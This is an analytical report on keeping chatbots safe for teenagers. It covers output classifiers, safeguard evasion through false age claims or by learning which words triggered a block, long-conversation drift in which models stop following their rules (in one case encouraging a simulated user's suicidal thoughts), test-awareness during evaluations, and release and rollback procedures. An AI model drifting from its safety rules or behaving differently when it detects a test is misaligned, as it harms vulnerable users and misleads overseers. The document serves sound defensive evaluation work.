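A content classifier gives the service a second chance to stop a bad reply. It scores the text without taking part in the conversation, so a user can't weaken its checks by arguing with the chatbot for an hour. A classifier that checks replies can also catch prohibited content, such as an explicit scene, when the request for it looked innocent.

Classifiers are particularly useful with an age-conditional policy. If the blocking threshold depends on the account's age group, a teenager who convinces the chat model that she is 25 still faces the teen threshold. If the chat model chooses the threshold, the same false claim could defeat both the model's age rules and the classifier.

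Suppose that under attack the chat model gives a bad reply 5% of the time and the classifier misses 10% of those replies, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. Over 50 independent attempts, the classifier reduces the chance of at least one success from 92% to 22%. But the replies that get past a model may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise. If it misses 40% of them, the chance only falls to 64%. A company should therefore test the classifier on replies that jailbreaks actually produced, because it may score much better on ordinary text.

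OpenAI relied on this kind of barrier when it released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than the previous model on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI said an additional system-level safeguard was meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and added further protections against misuse, along with monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In one set of tests, the safeguards around Astra blocked 85% of high-risk cyber activity in the standard setup but missed the rest. That figure can't be applied to teenagers' chats, where the material and the classifiers are different.

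A classifier designed for children can look for more than forbidden content. Arif and colleagues trained KIDGuardLlama to score replies for qualities such as emotional support and suitability for a child's age. About 80% of its scores exactly matched those of the larger AI judge it learned from, and about 96% were within one point. This suggests that a service could check replies cheaply, but the two models could agree and both be wrong. KIDGuardLlama is designed for ages 7 to 11, so a company would need to retrain and retest it for teenagers.

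Explaining why a message was blocked can also help an attacker. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked them, which let them probe for weaknesses far more systematically than ordinary users could. A teenager who learns which word caused a block can use a different one. A service can explain the general rule, such as no romantic role-play, without showing the score or the words that triggered the block.

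The service can also count blocked attempts across conversations, which a chat model may not do if each new chat starts without memory of the last. OpenAI may apply stricter blocking to an account with a pattern of risky biology or cybersecurity requests. A teen service could do the same for repeated attempts at sexual role-play. It should treat repeated messages about self-harm differently, because a teenager who keeps rewording a question about suicide may be asking for help, and locking her account could cut her off from it.

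## Changes over long conversations and model updates

A chatbot can stop following its teen rules even when nobody is trying to break them. Within a conversation, this usually happens gradually, as the exchange grows and the rules at its start have less effect on each reply. It can also happen suddenly when the company replaces the model. A tester can find gradual drift by holding a long conversation, but needs replies saved from the old model to find changes between versions.

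### Why rules weaken as a chat grows

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same chat. One is attention decay. To write each new token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, and in each of its attention calculations the weights add up to 1. An instruction at the start therefore competes with everything written since. Suppose the instruction has m tokens, the rest of the conversation has n, and the model gives each instruction token k times the weight of an ordinary one. The instruction's share of the attention is:

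k × m / (k × m + n)

With a 200-token teen rule and k = 10, the share falls from 91% to 9% as the rest of the chat grows from 200 tokens to 20,000. Real models make many such calculations at once, and some may still give the instruction a lot of weight, so the formula only shows why length could matter. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested attention decay as a cause.

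A model can also restate a rule correctly and still break it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tests for this by having a model develop a proposal over six turns under fixed constraints. It classifies a case as "knows-but-violates" if the model can repeat the constraints with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal breaks one. So asking a chatbot to state its rules for teenagers is a poor way to check whether it follows them.

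The model's own replies can add to the drift. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which each reply contains guesses about what the user wants. These guesses stay in the conversation, where later replies build on them and the user's reactions correct them. A teenager who answers warmly when the chatbot sounds affectionate, and curtly when it suggests talking to her mother, could unintentionally make it more affectionate within that chat.

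### Experiments on long conversations

The user's mood can also move a model away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models played 275 roles, and calculated the direction that separates the default assistant from the average role. They then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default character when helping with code and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the latter about AI.

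A model can move away from its default without causing harm, since some roles are harmless. But the further a model was from its default after one turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position, so the models didn't simply drift further with every turn. A practical question could therefore bring a model back towards its default. A distressed teenager is less likely to ask one, because her next message will probably be about her distress too. Roles such as "bard" and, in Gemma, "romantic" lay far from the default, so a companion character may start a conversation at a position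 that a general assistant reaches only later.

Leins and colleagues tested longer conversations, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. Four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within those 14 replies, which means the models had largely stopped acting as instructed.

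Lu and colleagues' models drifted away from their default character, while Leins and colleagues' models drifted the opposite way, leaving an assigned one. The difference matters for teen rules because a shared model that loses the instruction to apply the under-18 rules falls back on its default, which is the way it treats adults. A cautious model that loses an instruction to be playful, by contrast, may become safer.

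A teen-tuned model doesn't depend on such an instruction, but its training may still have less effect later in a chat. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method, trained only on single replies, that steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token. Although the steering stayed on throughout the conversation, it scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original scored 0.75 at turn 10. Steering towards a concept isn't the same as teen tuning, but the result is a good reason to include long conversations in a teen model's training.

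Some models drift less than others. In a four-turn example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 followed its writing constraints, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit by its second turn. Four turns are too few to show that a model is stable. Even 28 turns could fit into one evening, while the Setzer and Habib complaints describe months of exchanges. None of these experiments tested a teen policy, so they are better evidence that drift happens than of how fast a teen product would drift.

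### What OpenAI has acknowledged and changed

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. This admission is strong evidence that the problem was real, because the company had good reason to play it down. OpenAI didn't say how often it happened or after how many messages.

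A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By late October, the company had updated ChatGPT's default model and begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It also built a test from long conversations in which models were especially likely to fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

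In May 2026, OpenAI reported further training to help ChatGPT use earlier parts of a conversation when judging a later request. For example, a request for help with a letter to friends is ordinary unless the user has already written that she wants to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave teenagers at very different levels of risk.

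### OpenAI's simulated conversations

OpenAI also tests its models in conversations with simulated users, who are meant to be realistic but adversarial. They respond to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop in ways a fixed script wouldn't allow. The scores below are the share of the model's messages that don't break OpenAI's policies.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
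|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

Between the June model and Sol, the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI found this increase statistically significant, unlike the smaller ones in the other two subjects. Sol's U18 score for single replies about self-harm was slightly higher than the June model's, so a company that tested only single replies could have missed the problem.

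OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects when it tested the new model with real users. The simulated users may have been more persistent than real ones. But an online test can also miss a real increase because these conversations are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a trial with 1,000,000 messages per model would include about 500 such messages for each. If the failure rate on them doubled from 2% to 4%, there would be about 10 failures with the old model and 20 with the new one, and a standard significance test would miss the difference about half the time. OpenAI has enough users to run a much larger trial, but it didn't publish the size of this one. It said it would investigate why the two tests gave different results.

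The share of safe messages also does not show how many conversations contain a failure. If each conversation had 20 model replies and failures were independent, a score of 0.901 would mean that about 88% of conversations contained at least one failure (1 − 0.901²⁰), compared with 49% at the June score. If failures were instead concentrated in conversations where every reply was bad, the same 0.901 score would mean that only about 10% contained one. OpenAI could show parents which estimate is closer to the truth by publishing the share of conversations without any failure. The test cases are deliberately hard, so none of these figures describes ordinary use.

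OpenAI doesn't report the simulations separately for teenagers, so the results can't show whether the model keeps following the U18 rules on romance or emotional dependence over a long chat.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulations. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no statistically significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts. A student whose account used GPT-6 Sol or Luna at launch may have had a model about as weak on self-harm as the one in August.

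### How an update can change teen behaviour

An update can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, released seven weeks apart. The not_unsafe score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in the August version to 0.976 in the October version, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The tests use hard cases, so the change in everyday use was probably smaller, but the results of a school's August test would still have been badly out of date by mid-October.

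If OpenAI had kept a separate teen model and retrained only the adult one that October, teenagers would have stayed on the version that scored 0.507 for emotional reliance. An older teen model may also respond badly when engineers rewrite the system prompt or add a memory feature with the new adult model in mind. But retraining the adult model does not change the teen model's parameters, so earlier tests of the teen model remain useful until another part of the product changes.

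A shared model gets improvements immediately, but it can also accidentally lose the behaviour meant for teenagers. Retraining it to write better code or sound warmer adjusts many of the same parameters that produce its cautious replies to them. If the new training includes no teen examples, it doesn't penalise the model for becoming less cautious with teenagers. Training for warmth is especially risky because a warmer model may imply that it has feelings, which the rules for teenagers prohibit.

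The paired test can detect this loss. Suppose the old model withheld restricted material in 180 of 200 requests with the minor condition on and in 16 of the same 200 with it off. The new model withholds it in 150 with the condition on and 14 with it off. The effect of the minor condition has fallen from 0.82 to 0.68, but a test on adult accounts alone would show almost no change.

Improvements can also be temporary. The self-harm score in OpenAI's simulations rose by 0.115 between May and June 2026, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by August. OpenAI hasn't explained the decline, so retraining for another purpose may not have caused it. A company should therefore check whether problems it has already fixed return in each release.

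### A release procedure

Before releasing a new model, the company should test it on a fixed regression set, a collection of requests that never changes between versions. The set should include every serious failure the company has found, along with harmless questions that earlier versions wrongly refused. OpenAI does something similar for Astra with jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing.

The company should compare the old and new models case by case, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Suppose that out of 500 cases, 30 that used to pass now fail and 12 that used to fail now pass. The overall pass rate has dropped by only 3.6 percentage points. But if the models were equally good, the 42 changed cases would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time, so the decline is probably real.

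The next step is to test the model on new cases, because developers may have trained it on the old ones. Staff can write these from recent complaints and from slang and online challenges that appeared after they built the regression set. Someone outside the training team should hold the new cases until the model is finished.

The company should then run long conversations with simulated teenagers, at lengths of perhaps 10, 30 and 100 turns. *DIAL*'s comparison is worth copying here. The tester puts the same request to the model in a fresh chat and late in a long one, then subtracts:

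drift = pass rate in a fresh chat − pass rate late in a long chat

She should also record how many conversations contain any failure and the turn at which it first appears. The simulations have to resemble real use, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In simulated coding tasks, 8.83% of Astra's runs contained reasoning that suggested awareness of a test, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

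Developers can also simulate the release on past conversations before any teenager uses the new model. OpenAI's original system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content this way. In a long chat, however, the user was responding to the old model, so their later messages may not fit the new model's replies.

The company should release the new model to real teenagers only after that, starting with perhaps 1% of their accounts and then 10%. It should compare these accounts with others still using the old model on the same days, since distress may rise during exams with either model. Trying the model on adults first may catch crashes and general problems, but it won't show whether the teen rules work.

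Before the rollout, the company should write down what would make it reverse the release. For example, it could go back to the old model if the share of bad replies in the self-harm simulations rises by more than two percentage points, or if a reviewer confirms that a teenager received instructions for self-harm. Under that rule, the fall from 0.967 to 0.901 would have stopped the August release for teenagers. A company could reasonably choose a looser threshold, but choosing it after seeing the results would tempt the company to pick one that the new model passes.

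A company can reverse an update more easily if it has a separate teen model, because the reversal doesn't affect adults. A company with a shared model can keep teenagers on the previous version while adults move to the new one, but it then has to run two models for a while.

### Remedies for drift within a conversation

The remedies differ mainly in what text the model works from when the teenager continues.

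| Remedy | What the model receives next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the age condition | The same conversation, with a new copy of the rules | Slows drift without stopping it |
| Break reminder | The same conversation, if the user returns to it | The user can ignore it |
| Session limit | The same conversation, later on | Can interrupt a teenager in distress |
| Fresh context | Only the new message and any notes carried over | Can lose earlier warning signs |
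| Structured format that ends | A new activity with a fixed length | Offers little room to talk about one's own life |

Leins and colleagues' results suggest that reminders should be complete and frequent. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the drift by 35% to 38%, compared with 22% to 27% for a two-sentence reminder. Each reminder applied to only one reply, and the effect faded quickly. With the full description, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.82 points over stretches that included a reminder and fell by 5.19 over stretches without one. A service with an age-conditional policy should therefore attach the teen rules to every message, which adds little overhead if the rules are short.

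The researchers also tried targeted corrections. A second AI model compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and wrote instructions about what had changed, which slowed the drift by 87%. A teen service could do the same with an instruction such as "The last three replies used pet names, so stop using them." This figure may overstate the benefit, because the second model could see the ratings the researchers used to measure success. Sending a fixed reminder only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending it on a schedule.

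A developer with access to the model's internals can also limit how far it moves from its default character. Lu and colleagues did this with a method called activation capping, which changes the model's internal state h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction towards the default assistant, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the current state lies in that direction, and τ is the minimum allowed. The formula raises ⟨h, v⟩ to τ when it falls below τ and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of general ability. It would suit a homework assistant better than a platform for fictional characters, whose appeal depends on the model acting as someone other than the default assistant.

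Break reminders and session limits affect the teenager's behavior but don't change the model's context. OpenAI includes break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, but its launch announcement gives no figures on how often teenagers stop when they see one. A time limit can protect sleep and reduce dependence, but it has to be very short to prevent drift. A teenager can get through 28 turns in well under half an hour, so a two-hour daily limit like Character.AI's leaves plenty of time for the model to start following its rules less reliably. Capping the number of messages in each chat, with an exception for users in crisis, would address drift more directly.

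Starting a new chat removes the old role-play and the model's earlier replies. It won't help much if the teenager's next message itself moves the model away from its default. It can also remove warning signs, such as a mention of self-harm an hour earlier. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

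The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a student's essay about suicide as a confession of suicidal thoughts. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't carry signs of growing dependence into a new chat.

If every story in a structured format ends within 20 turns, the company can test the longest conversation a teenager could have. In open-ended chat, some teenagers will go on longer than any test did. The structured format loses this advantage if the next story continues from the text of the last one, so the company should carry over only what the new story needs, such as the characters' names.
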